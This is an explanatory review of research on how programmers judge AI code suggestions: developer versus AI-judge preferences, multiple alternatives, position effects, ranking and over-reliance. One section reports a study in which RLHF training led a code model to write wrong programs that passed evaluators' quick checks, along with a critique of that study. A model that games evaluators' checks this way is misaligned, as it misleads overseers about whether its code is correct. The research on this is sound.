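Researchers can also study choices that developers have already made to find which features the preferred code tends to have. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 500 choices each for inline completions, edits and chat answers. In each case, a developer had chosen between two versions written by AI models.

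For each form, the researchers compiled ten criteria, such as clarity, conciseness and error handling, with the help of a language model and three engineers. Another model, GPT-5.1, assessed which version in each pair did better on each criterion. The researchers then estimated how much each criterion counted in the developers' choices and in those of 13 AI "judges", models asked to pick the better version from the same pairs. Companies and researchers use such judges because they cost less than human evaluators.

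The main results are differences between developers and AI judges, so they show what developers value more than the judges do, which isn't necessarily what developers value most.

- **Inline completions:** Developers give more weight to clear, explicit code and less to whether the code matches the expected behaviour and logic.
- **Edits:** Developers again give more weight to clarity.
- **Chat answers:** Developers give more weight to solutions that fit the particular subject and less to explanations of the code. The judges tend to prefer longer explanations and developers shorter ones.

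In one pair of completions, both calculated how many days in a row a share price had stayed at or below its current level. One set the result for the first day on a separate line, and the other calculated it in the general loop. The developer chose the one with the separate line, but five of the eight AI judges that gave consistent answers chose the other.

The differences are moderate. For clarity in completions, the gap between developers and GPT-5 is 0.5 on the scale the researchers used. If clarity had no effect on GPT-5's choices, a gap of this size would mean developers pick the clearer of two otherwise equal versions about 62% of the time.

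Developers give less weight than the judges to whether a completion does the right thing. This may be because the completions came from Copilot Arena, where people took a median of seven seconds to choose. Developers can spot clear names and explicit steps in that time, but they may need longer to check the logic. Mittal and colleagues suggest another reason, that developers know things about their project and their team's conventions that a judge can't see in the file.

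Another limitation of the completion results is that the researchers kept only cases in which the developer chose the second option, to exclude people who had accepted the first without looking at the second. The remaining choices may not represent those of developers in general.

The clarity judgments here also come from GPT-5.1. Developers don't all want the same thing, either. When human annotators reviewed 30 pairs of each form, their majority choice matched the original developer's for 83% of the completions, 70% of the chat answers and 67% of the edits, compared with 50% for guessing. A tool that writes code in the style most developers prefer will therefore still disappoint some of them.

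### Training models on human approval

People's preferences can also influence the code that models write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. This rewards correct code if people notice every mistake, but if they miss some, it rewards code that looks correct to them, and a model can raise its score by making mistakes they don't notice. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model aiming to deceive.

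In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in answers to questions about long stories and in programs. For the programs, they used Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small model by current standards, and difficult problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a model to predict them, so they observed how people judged code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the code-writing model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

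Such a reward can miss the error in the date function. Suppose the two simplest tests use 01/01/2026 and 05/05/2026. The month-first version passes both and gets the full reward, so training does not push the model to correct the order.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then evaluated programs written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could write tests and run the code, and earned more for correct verdicts.

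| | Effect of the training |
|---|---|
| Programs that were correct | Almost no change |
| Programs that people judged correct | Up 14.3 percentage points |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | Up from 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that people judged correct | Up 18.3 percentage points |

The last row shows the rise in false positives, or over-reliance. The researchers calculated it only for problems that the model got wrong both before and after its training, so that easier problems in one set couldn't distort the comparison. People approved about 18 more of every 100 incorrect programs after the training than before.

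The evaluators' comments suggest that they approved more of the trained model's programs because their checks found nothing wrong. After training, the model made fewer of the common errors that people look for, and more of its partly wrong programs passed all the evaluators' own tests. Developers often prefer clear code, but the programs were less readable after training, so pleasant style can't explain the higher approval.

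Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found what they consider major bugs. Their most serious objections concern the questions about stories. During training, the model received only about the first 480 tokens of stories that averaged around 5,000, so it usually lacked the information needed to answer. The model that predicted the ratings received none of the story. When they provided the full stories and made other changes, including using a newer model, training improved both the score and the accuracy of the answers. They replicated the study only partially, testing one of the two story experiments and having no people judge the answers.

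The programming experiment has a milder version of the same problem. The training software cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which truncated about 30% of them. A model given only part of a description may still pass the simplest tests but has little chance of passing all of them. Chandna and colleagues think the truncation could have contributed to the result, but say they would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model with complete descriptions.

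In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers argue that the setup is realistic because popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem.

The programming result is best taken as evidence of what can happen when training rewards only what people check in a hurry. It doesn't show how often current coding models produce misleading code. Training a model on all 34 tests would remove much of the incentive to produce such code, but the incentive would remain for requirements that no test covers.

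### The names programmers choose

Seeing a suggestion can affect the code that programmers write themselves. In an experiment with 12 participants, Lee and colleagues found that programmers chose more predictable names for things in their code when they could see suggestions. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain.

A predictable name is often a good one, because other programmers recognise it quickly, but it may leave out something specific to the project. A programmer working without AI suggestions might call the shop's input `dayFirstDate`, and anyone reading the function would see that `[month, day, year]` is in the wrong order. If the grey suggestion already uses the name `text`, the programmer may keep it.

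## Does showing several alternatives help?

Alternatives are two or more suggestions for the same place or request. They give a programmer another chance when the first suggestion is wrong, and comparing them can reveal a choice that is easy to miss in a single suggestion. If one suggestion for `parseDate` begins with `[month, day, year]` and another with `[day, month, year]`, the programmer has a reason to ask which order the shop uses. But every alternative takes time to read, and the programmer still has to pick the right one.

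### The arithmetic of several attempts

Suppose a model writes *k* versions of a function, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.6 and *k* = 5, this is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A model that is wrong four times in ten would almost always produce at least one right answer in five attempts.

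Researchers often score code models with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts passes the tests. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) note in *Better Together?* that the evaluation of Codex, Copilot's first model, allowed 100 attempts, and that no engineer could review 100 versions, or even 25, especially without tests to sort them.

Pass@k uses tests to identify a correct attempt. A programmer who has no such tests and can't tell which version is correct is choosing at random, and will be right 60% of the time no matter how many versions the tool shows.

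Versions also tend to fail on the same tasks, because the same model writes them in response to the same request. If nothing in the request or the surrounding code indicates that the shop writes dates with the day first, all five versions of `parseDate` may treat the first number as the month. If every version fails on the same 30% of tasks, showing more versions can't raise the chance that at least one is right above 70%. The table compares this case with independent failures. In this case, each version is right about 86% of the time on the remaining tasks, which keeps a single version right 60% of the time overall.

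| Versions shown | At least one right, independent failures | At least one right, all fail together on 30% of tasks | Right if the programmer picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% | 60% |

The gain from each additional version also shrinks quickly. If the versions fail independently, the second adds 24 percentage points and the fifth only 1.5. If they share failures, the second adds about 9 points, and all later versions together add less than 2.

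### One translation or five

Weisz and colleagues tested the effect of showing alternatives with 32 people at IBM who write code for work. Each participant translated two data structures from Java to Python: a trie, which is useful for looking up words, and a priority queue, which keeps the most urgent item first. They had 30 minutes for each, which was not enough time to finish, and could run code and search the web.

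Participants did one of the two tasks without AI and the other with translations by TransCoder, a model that converts code from one programming language to another. The researchers randomly decided whether each person got one translation or five, and whether the quality was better or worse.

Having any AI help cut errors per line from 0.63 to 0.31 and raised the share of methods (functions that belong to a data structure) that worked correctly from about a third to half. Much of this improvement came from the translations themselves, which averaged 0.37 errors per line before anyone edited them.

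Having five translations instead of one did not measurably improve the code, but it made the work more unpleasant:

| | One translation | Five translations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per line in the finished code | 0.32 | About 0.30 |
| Methods that worked | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| Mental demand (out of 20) | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Frustration (out of 20) | 4.9 | 9.1 |

(The paper prints 0.50 errors per line for five translations, but this must be a misprint, because the average for both groups together is 0.31.)

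Nine of the 16 people given five translations said they had too many, while three of the 16 given one wanted more. The quality of the translations affected the finished code more than their number did. People with better translations ended up with 0.22 errors per line, compared with 0.40 for those with worse ones.

With 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Based on a rough calculation from the reported figures, five translations could have lowered the share of working methods by as much as 10 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13.

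Participants who received five translations also had less to choose from than it might seem. The next table compares the best of their five with the single translation that other participants received for the same task and quality level.

| | Working methods: single | Working methods: best of five | Errors per line: single | Errors per line: best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trie, worse quality | 58% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.37 |
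| Trie, better quality | 67% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Priority queue, worse quality | 33% | 33% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Priority queue, better quality | 44% | 56% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Even someone who always recognised the best translation would have gained working methods in only one of the four cases. In the worse-quality trie set, all five translations had the same share of working methods. They seem to have failed on the same methods, although the figures don't show whether each got different ones right. If they did, a participant could have combined the working methods.

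Some participants tried to use several of the translations. One went through the data structure method by method, chose a version of each from the five files, and tested the code along the way. Another chose one complete translation, compared it with the Java code line by line, and checked the other four when something looked wrong. People who copied pieces from several files sometimes left out code or documentation.

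Weisz and colleagues had thought that participants might find errors by looking for differences between the translations. They suspect that keeping track of several similar-looking files took too much effort. The files were in separate editor tabs, and one participant complained of losing sight of them while switching. Another wanted a tool to show the differences. The result therefore applies to people who get five whole files and no help comparing them. TransCoder is also obsolete, and a stronger model might produce five usable translations, leaving even less reason to read more than one.

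Recent Python use was the only factor that predicted whether people would end up with fewer errors per line than the best translation they had received. The number of translations didn't predict this, though people who received five had a harder standard to beat, since the best of five is likely to be better. The result suggests that being able to judge the code matters more than having more translations.

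### The cost of reading more

Choosing from a long list takes time even when each item is a single name. Jin and Servant (2018), in *The Hidden Cost of Code Completion*, analysed recordings of developers using IntelliSense's completion lists in Microsoft's Visual Studio. Half the lists had four names or fewer, but about 16% had 250, the maximum. The selected name was further down in longer lists, typically around 15th in a list of 250. Developers also took longer to select from longer lists, and more often selected nothing.

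These are correlations, and length may not be the only cause. A long list can appear because the developer has typed only a letter or two, perhaps while still unsure what they want. IntelliSense also opens lists automatically, and ignoring one while typing takes almost no effort. Each delay was short, but developers see such lists constantly.

Developers have to read each version of `parseDate`, which takes longer than finding a name they already have in mind. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that checking a version takes 5 seconds and using a correct one saves 20 seconds of writing. The table shows the average time saved by a developer who always recognises a correct version, under the same two assumptions about failures as before.

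| | Independent failures | All fail together on 30% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 7 seconds saved | 7 seconds saved |
| Up to five, stopping at the first right one | 11.5 seconds saved | 2.4 seconds saved |
| Reading all five before choosing | 5 seconds lost | 11 seconds lost |

Alternatives are worthwhile if they fail independently and the programmer stops reading once one looks right. If they fail on the same tasks, the programmer reads all five on those tasks and still has to write the code. Even someone with perfect judgement would then save more time by reading one suggestion and giving up if it is wrong. This calculation counts only time, not the value of avoiding a serious error.

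A tool can also compare the alternatives itself and show the programmer only its choice. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) describes one such method, which selects from 25 candidate programs by asking a language model pairwise questions. Other methods rank candidates by running tests on them. But *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that language models also have difficulty with long lists, choosing less accurately as the number of options grows. Its tasks involved text rather than code.

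### Looking through a panel of suggestions

Copilot's panel, which showed up to ten suggestions in a separate window, was more popular than TransCoder's set of five files. Barke and colleagues found that programmers used the panel mainly when exploring. Several used it instead of searching Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

Participants didn't always look for one complete answer. One had forgotten how to create a hash map, a kind of lookup table, in Java. The suggestions surrounded that step with unnecessary formatting code, so the participant copied only the line they needed. Another studied one suggestion, noticed that it didn't call a function they wanted, and looked for a similar suggestion that did.

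Showing several versions also lets a programmer combine parts of them. A version of `parseDate` that wrongly reads the month first may still contain a good check for impossible dates, which the programmer can add to another version. The combined function is new code, however, and needs its own checking. The formula for at least one right answer doesn't account for the benefit of combining versions, because it counts each version as either right or wrong.

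The panel also overwhelmed some participants. Five of the 20 disliked having it open in a separate window, and one said it was far more useful to see a suggestion where it would go. Another spent a long time trying to work out how the suggestions differed and wanted the tool to highlight the differences. *Navigating Complexity in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2023) presents an early prototype that highlights the differences between several answers to the same programming question.

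Some participants used the panel to judge how confident Copilot was. One had never used a particular Python networking library, but accepted the code because several suggestions called the same function and Copilot seemed to have "seen this pattern enough". Repetition can indicate that a function exists and that programmers commonly use it this way. It is weaker evidence that the code is right for the purpose, because all the suggestions come from one model.

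Agreement can sometimes be a bad sign. Suppose that on 30% of tasks the model makes the same mistake in all five versions. On the other 70%, each version independently has an 86% chance of being right, and wrong versions differ from each other. All five will then be right on about 33% of tasks and share a mistake on 30%. When the programmer sees five versions that agree, the chance that they are right is only 33/63, or about 52%. That is lower than the 60% for a single version, because a shared mistake always produces agreement, while a right answer often appears next to a wrong one. These figures are invented, but agreement is reassuring only if the model rarely repeats its mistakes.

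### Alternatives inside the code

*HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a VS Code extension that offers alternatives for individual decisions within a suggestion. A language model writes code one token at a time, assigning probabilities to possible next tokens at each step. Most tools show only the finished code, but this extension also shows some of the other options from those steps.

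HILDE has Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write a suggestion and list the likely alternatives for each token. The model completes the line for each alternative so the programmer can see the resulting code. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, then explains how each alternative differs from the original and rates how much the difference matters.

HILDE highlights tokens based on both this rating and the first model's uncertainty. Uncertainty alone worked badly because it could be high for something trivial, such as a variable name, and low for a common but unsafe function. When the programmer selects an alternative, HILDE rewrites the rest of the suggestion to fit it.

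In one of the researchers' examples, the model suggests scrambling a new user's password with the SHA-256 algorithm before storing it. SHA-256 runs so fast that an attacker who steals the database can try huge numbers of guesses. HILDE highlights the algorithm's name and offers `scrypt` as an alternative, with an explanation that it makes such guessing much harder.

The researchers tested HILDE with 16 students and two professional engineers. All used AI programming tools at least a few times a week, but on average they rated their knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5. Each person did two short tasks with HILDE and two with a baseline tool. The baseline used the same model and offered up to five complete versions of each suggestion, without highlights or explanations. The tasks, in Python and C, came from earlier security studies, and the instructions didn't tell participants to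 focus on security.

| | HILDE | Up to five complete versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of vulnerabilities | 2.67 | 3.89 |
| Deliberate security repairs, all participants | 30 | 12 |
| Average time before accepting a suggestion | 76 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Average time per task | 515 seconds | 396 seconds |

Participants left 31% fewer vulnerabilities in their code with HILDE (p = 0.01). They also took longer per task, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

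The baseline sometimes failed because none of its versions was safe. For the password task, it offered only SHA-256 without a salt, which is random data added to each password before hashing. Everyone who used the baseline for this task stored passwords insecurely. Five people took repetition across the baseline's versions as a sign of correctness, and one of them concluded that the repeated code was "the only true way to do this". Some of Barke and colleagues' participants had also taken repetition as a sign of correctness when using Copilot.

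In other cases, the baseline offered a safe version and the participant didn't recognise its value. One participant looked at several ways of reading a user's input, some of them safe, and thought they had heard that `scanf` was insecure. They still accepted an insecure version because they thought security didn't really matter for the task. Another picked a safer function without knowing why it was safer.

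HILDE's alternatives were incomplete too. In a task similar to the folder task in Perry and colleagues' experiment, participants using HILDE often chose an alternative that blocks paths such as `/safedir/../secret`. But none of them protected the code against symbolic links, which are shortcuts that can point to files elsewhere. The only person who fixed the whole problem used the baseline and consulted outside documentation. Someone who has just replaced a dangerous option with a safer one may assume the problem is solved.

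The experiment doesn't show how much of HILDE's benefit came from the alternatives themselves. HILDE also drew attention to particular places in the code and explained the options, and the researchers had adjusted its prompt slightly to favor security. Telling a developer that one option is more secure is a strong hint, and the baseline gave no such hints. The researchers also chose tasks for which the model was likely to write vulnerable code, so the benefit in ordinary work could be much smaller.

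Choosing an alternative in HILDE could change code further down and undo earlier choices, which some participants didn't bother to restore. Three participants sometimes found the highlights or the number of options overwhelming. Several said they would use HILDE for unfamiliar work but preferred the baseline when they wanted a quick answer, which fits Barke and colleagues' distinction between exploration and acceleration.

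On average, participants reported no more mental effort with HILDE than with the baseline, but people may not notice extra effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, 2026), 20 novice computer science students reviewed Java code with and without AI assistance while also reacting to a signal. Slower reactions indicate a higher mental load. AI assistance slowed their reactions by 11.2%, but their ratings of the workload didn't change. A questionnaire therefore might not detect extra effort with HILDE, but White didn't vary the number of suggestions, so the result doesn't show that HILDE takes more effort.

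Participants also rated the alternatives in the two tools as about equally helpful, although their code was safer with HILDE. A company that asked its developers which kind of alternatives was more helpful might therefore miss the difference in safety.

### Alternatives that distract

Extra options can draw attention away from a simple mistake. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience. Llama-3.1-70B wrote and ran code to analyse a company's sales data, and participants read a description of the method and results instead of the code. The researchers warned them that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who found the most flaws.

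Ten people read descriptions in ordinary paragraphs, then another 18 read versions divided into steps. In half of the second group's eight tasks, each step also came with two alternative methods, such as other ways to measure a forecast's accuracy.

One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI's analysis tested only one price, $1,000. Five of the ten people who read ordinary paragraphs noticed this. Eight of the nine who read clear steps noticed it, but only four of the nine who read clear steps and alternatives did. The groups are so small that the difference between eight and four could be due to chance. If it is real, the extra text may have made the flaw harder to notice.

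The other tasks didn't show a consistent pattern. On three of the eight, including the pricing task, people found more flaws in total without the alternatives. Virk and Liu note that the alternatives for these tasks were technical and the flaws were simpler. On four others, people found many more flaws with the alternatives, but those flaws weren't directly related to the options shown. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives may have encouraged people to think more critically in general, and they describe this as early evidence.

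Participants also differed in whether they recognised that an alternative was better than the AI's choice, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference. The study is weak evidence about programmers, who can read and run the code, but they could be distracted in a similar way. A programmer deciding whether to parse a date with a regular expression or `split` is thinking about technique, and may not check whether the day or the month comes first.

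### When alternatives are worth reading

Alternatives are most likely to prompt useful checking when they differ on a question the programmer can answer. Two versions of `parseDate` that differ only in the order of `day` and `month` draw attention to that order, which the shop's programmer can check in seconds. Five versions that parse the text differently but all read the month first mostly give the programmer more to read, and because they all agree, the mistaken month-first order may look like standard practice.

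An explanation can help a programmer who doesn't know enough to choose, as HILDE's did for storing passwords. But a model wrote that explanation, so it can be wrong too. For important decisions, the programmer may still need the documentation, as the symbolic links example shows.

Alternatives are more useful to someone who is looking for an approach than to someone who already knows the next line. A tool could therefore show one suggestion by default and offer others on request, or mark the few places where another version would behave differently. Weisz and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that shows a single translation and highlights the parts that have alternatives. The programmer would read one version and a few differences instead of five whole files. HILDE's results support the idea, but nobody has yet tested it separately from the explanations.

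Showing several versions of the suggested code can reveal only the decisions on which they differ. If every version reads dates month first, there is no difference to highlight, and the programmer needs another check, such as a test that expects 03/04/2026 to be read as 3 April.

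## Does the order of alternatives decide what is chosen?

When a tool shows two versions of `parseDate`, the programmer's choice may depend on which one comes first. Researchers call it a position effect when an option's place in the display changes how often people choose it. To measure this effect, they have to randomize the order. Otherwise, people may choose the first option more often only because it is better.

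### Two completions in random order

The strongest field evidence comes from Copilot Arena, a VS Code extension that shows two completions from different models, one above the other, and randomly chooses which goes on top. Chi and colleagues used it to compare ten models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old.

Some details of the display removed other reasons to prefer the upper completion. The extension waited until both models had finished, so neither completion appeared before the other. It showed both entirely in grey, including the line the programmer had already begun, because users in pilot studies found it confusing when only the lower one included the whole line. If the two completions were identical, it showed just one. But the programmer still pressed Tab to accept the upper completion and Shift+Tab to accept the lower.

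Users made 11,604 choices between two completions and picked the first 86% of the time. If only the code had mattered, they would have picked it about half the time. Chi and colleagues had reported 82% in an earlier blog post on the site of Arena, which publishes model rankings.

Because the order was random, one can estimate how many choices depended on it. Users who judge by the code alone would pick the first completion half the time. The first completion would be chosen 86% of the time if users picked it for its position in 72% of cases and judged by the code in the other 28%, since 72% plus half of 28% is 86%.

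This estimate assumes that the order doesn't affect whether people choose at all, which is doubtful. Someone who dislikes the upper completion may keep typing without looking at the lower one, and then no choice enters the data. Users may have judged the first completion carefully against what they needed, but not against the second, so the 86% doesn't mean that most of them ignored the code.

The code also made some difference to how often users accepted the lower completion. According to the blog post, they accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completion 23.4% of the time when it was at the bottom, compared with 12.8% for one of Google's Gemini models.

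### Why people take the first one

The simplest explanation for users choosing the first completion is that its key is easier to use. Tab takes one keystroke, and people who use other completion tools are used to it. To find out whether users pressed it by reflex, Chi and colleagues looked at how long they took. The median was 6 seconds for the first completion and 9 seconds for the second, so the researchers concluded that users weren't choosing the first automatically.

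The six-second median rules out the possibility that most users pressed Tab as soon as the pair appeared, but it doesn't show how many chose within a second. Six seconds is also long enough to read only the upper completion, or to read both, decide that either would do, and press the easier key. Users may also have spent some of that time thinking about other code.

Another explanation is that people read from the top and stop at the first completion that is good enough. This fits the timing, because someone who takes the second completion has usually read both.

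The researchers also compared decision times with the similarity of the two completions. They measured similarity with the Levenshtein ratio, which reflects how many characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They left out comments, as well as pairs that were identical or very different. Users who chose the second completion took longer when the two were more similar, presumably because they were looking for the difference, but users who chose the first did not take longer. Many of them may have read only the upper completion, or they may have thought two similar completions were equally good and so had no reason to work out how they differed.

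Stopping early can't easily explain the whole effect. Suppose users find each completion good enough with probability *a*, independently, and always read the second if the first fails. The first completion's share of the choices is then

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*a*) = 1 / (2 − *a*).

If *a*, the share of completions users find good enough, is 30%, the first completion gets only 59% of the choices. For it to get 86%, users would have to find about 84% of completions good enough, far more than programmers usually accept. With *a* at 30%, it would get 86% only if users who rejected it considered the second completion less than a quarter of the time and otherwise kept typing.

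People may also believe that the tool puts its best suggestion first. One participant in Barke and colleagues' study assumed that Copilot had ranked the suggestions in its panel and that the top one must be closest to what they wanted. Another examined the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest. In Copilot Arena, this assumption would have been wrong because the order was random.

Barke and colleagues call this behaviour anchoring. The participant who skimmed the later suggestions was looking for one that resembled the first but also called a particular function, so the first suggestion had become the standard for judging the others. If the first version of `parseDate` begins with `[month, day, year]`, a programmer may see `[day, month, year]` in the second as odd, although it is right for the shop. Two participants out of 20 are too few to show how common anchoring is, but the observation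 suggests that the easier key isn't the only cause of position effects, because the participant who skimmed was already favouring the first suggestion before choosing any code.

Position effects also occur outside programming. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites eye-tracking and click studies that found them in search results. In its own experiment, people and AI agents chose from 48 randomly ordered songs, and a song's position influenced people more than it influenced the agents.

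Two changes to Copilot Arena would help separate the explanations. Letting half the users accept the lower completion with Tab would show how much the key affects their choice, and telling half of them that the order is random would show how much they rely on an assumed ranking.

### The order of files in code review

Order can affect attention even when people are supposed to read everything. GitHub and similar tools list the changed files in a code review alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. This held after they controlled for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests.

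They then asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files of similar length. The participants didn't know that the first and last files each contained a defect. One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, and the other was a missing `break` statement that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the UK. The researchers randomized which of these two files came first.

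| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing membership level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount rule was statistically significant. The chance of finding the defect fell from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of about 41%. The paper reports this as 64% lower odds, where odds are the ratio of successes to failures.

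Participants had the first file on the screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers' attention fades, or that they have too much to keep in mind by the time they reach the last file. Afterwards, about three-quarters of participants said that the position of each defect hadn't influenced whether they found it, so asking programmers whether they favour the first suggestion may not reveal the effect of order either.

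In a larger study, *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 merged pull requests and found only a slight connection between a file's position and bugs fixed later. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix for that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% in 30th position. The overall association was very weak (Cohen's *d* = 0.044, where 0.2 is usually considered small). The order may not be the cause, because only large pull requests have a 30th file, and alphabetical order can place certain kinds of file near the end. The next fix may also be for a bug that existed before the pull request or was introduced after it.

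These studies concern code written mostly by people. Reviewing files also differs from choosing between suggestions, because a reviewer who neglects the last file may miss a defect there, but if a programmer ignores the second completion and the first is right, the code is no less correct.

### When the first choice is good enough

Suppose a tool shows two versions of a function, each with a 60% chance of being right, independently of the other. Both are right 36% of the time, and neither is right 16% of the time. The order can affect whether the developer chooses a correct version only in the other 48% of cases, where exactly one is right.

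As in the earlier example with several versions, a person who chooses by position when the alternatives are in random order is right 60% of the time, while a person with perfect judgement is right 84% of the time.

Now suppose the tool ranks the versions and puts the right one first in 80% of the cases where they differ. Someone who takes the first version 86% of the time, regardless of the code, chooses the right one in 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.2 = 71.6% of those cases. Their total across all cases is 36% + 0.48 × 71.6%, or about 70%.

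| How the person chooses | Right choice, random order | Right choice, good ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first 86% of the time, regardless of the code | 60% | 70% |
| Always takes the first | 60% | 74% |
| Takes the first in 72% of cases, otherwise judges perfectly | 67% | 77% |
| Judges perfectly | 84% | 84% |

With a random order, the person in the third row would also take the first version in 86% of the cases where the two differ. How often someone takes the first version therefore doesn't show how good their judgement is.

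Always taking the first version is a reasonable shortcut if the ranking is good and mistakes do little harm, but it still leaves the person with wrong code about a quarter of the time. If the ranking puts the right version first in only 30% of the cases where the versions differ, someone who always takes the first will be right about 50% of the time, which is worse than with a random order. This could happen at the British shop if the tool tends to put American date formats first.

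### How tools rank suggestions

A tool can rank suggestions by the probability the model assigns to them. A suggestion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer suggestions tend to score lower. A tool can reduce this bias by comparing the average score per token instead.

*Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion* (2020) describes a ranker that compares only the names in a given list. It represents the surrounding code and each name as a series of numbers, then scores how well each name matches the code. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for all the names. If `parse`, `now` and `UTC` score 2, 1 and 0 after `Date.`, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

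A high probability means that the code resembles the model's training data. If most of the date code in that data reads the month first, the model may rank the wrong version of `parseDate` above the right one.

Another method is to rank suggestions by how likely the programmer is to accept them, though this favours short pieces of code. Multiplying the chance of acceptance by the length can offset that bias. A 40-character suggestion with a 50% chance then scores 20, ahead of a 10-character one with a 90% chance, which scores 9. But if programmers often accept a particular mistake without noticing it, this method will still rank suggestions containing it highly.

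A learned ranker orders candidates using features of each candidate and its surroundings, weighted according to past choices. *All You Need Is Logs* (2022) describes one trained on anonymous records of how people used completion lists. On separate test records, it put the right item first 87.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the hand-written rules it was meant to replace. In a user trial, it reduced the average number of typing actions per completion from 2.07 to 1.83. These were ordinary completion lists, so the results don't show how well such a ranker would order whole functions.

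For longer code, a tool could use a language model to judge the alternatives. Mittal and colleagues tested 13 AI judges and found that even the best matched developers' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than guessing would. Many judges' choices also changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. For completions, Claude Sonnet 4 matched developers' choices on 68% of the pairs where its choice stayed the same after the swap, but on only 56% of pairs overall.

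Reward models, which give each version a score, avoid this problem because the order doesn't affect the score. But the two that Mittal and colleagues tested agreed with developers on only 51% and 61% of completions.

AI judges can favour either the first or the second option. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses models choosing between texts such as product descriptions and film summaries. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92% of the time in one set of comparisons, and GPT-3.5 chose the second 89% of the time in another. A tool that uses an AI judge should therefore show it each pair in both orders.

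### Why preference data need a random order

Companies can use programmers' choices to compare models or train a ranker, but only if they account for the order in which completions are shown. Suppose a tool always shows model A's completion above model B's. If programmers choose the top completion 86% of the time, A will win 86% of the comparisons even when the two models are equally good. A ranker trained on these choices will learn to put A first, and the next round of data will seem to confirm that ranking.

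Random order gives both models the same advantage from position, but it also makes differences between them look smaller. Suppose programmers choose by position alone 72% of the time, and prefer model A in 70% of the cases where they compare the code. A will win only 0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 70%, or about 56%, of all choices. The company needs many more choices to distinguish 56% from chance than it would to distinguish 70%.

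Copilot Arena's results show similarly small differences. Chi and colleagues ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength *β*. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

*e*^*β*ᵢ / (*e*^*β*ᵢ + *e*^*β*ⱼ).

The highest strength was 0.07, for DeepSeek Coder, and the lowest was −0.15, for GPT-4o mini, so DeepSeek Coder would beat GPT-4o mini only about 55% of the time. Programmers who compared the code may have had a much clearer preference.

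Other factors, such as length, still influence choices when the order is random. Users tended to choose the longer completion, so the researchers also calculated a ranking that adjusted for length and waiting time. A few mid-ranked models changed places, but the broad groups of stronger and weaker models stayed the same.

Programmers also lose the benefit of a good ranking when the order is random. In the example with two versions, the person who picks the first one 86% of the time would be right 60% of the time instead of 70%. A tool could randomise one display in ten and train only on those choices, which would lower that person's overall success rate by about 1 percentage point.

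## Which interface designs help people find errors?

Accepting a suggestion takes one key, but checking whether it is right takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance often results from people weighing that effort, perhaps without noticing, against what they expect to gain from checking. When checking doesn't seem worthwhile, they rely on the AI.

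In five studies, researchers asked a total of 731 people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In harder mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given explanations, because following an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for right ones.

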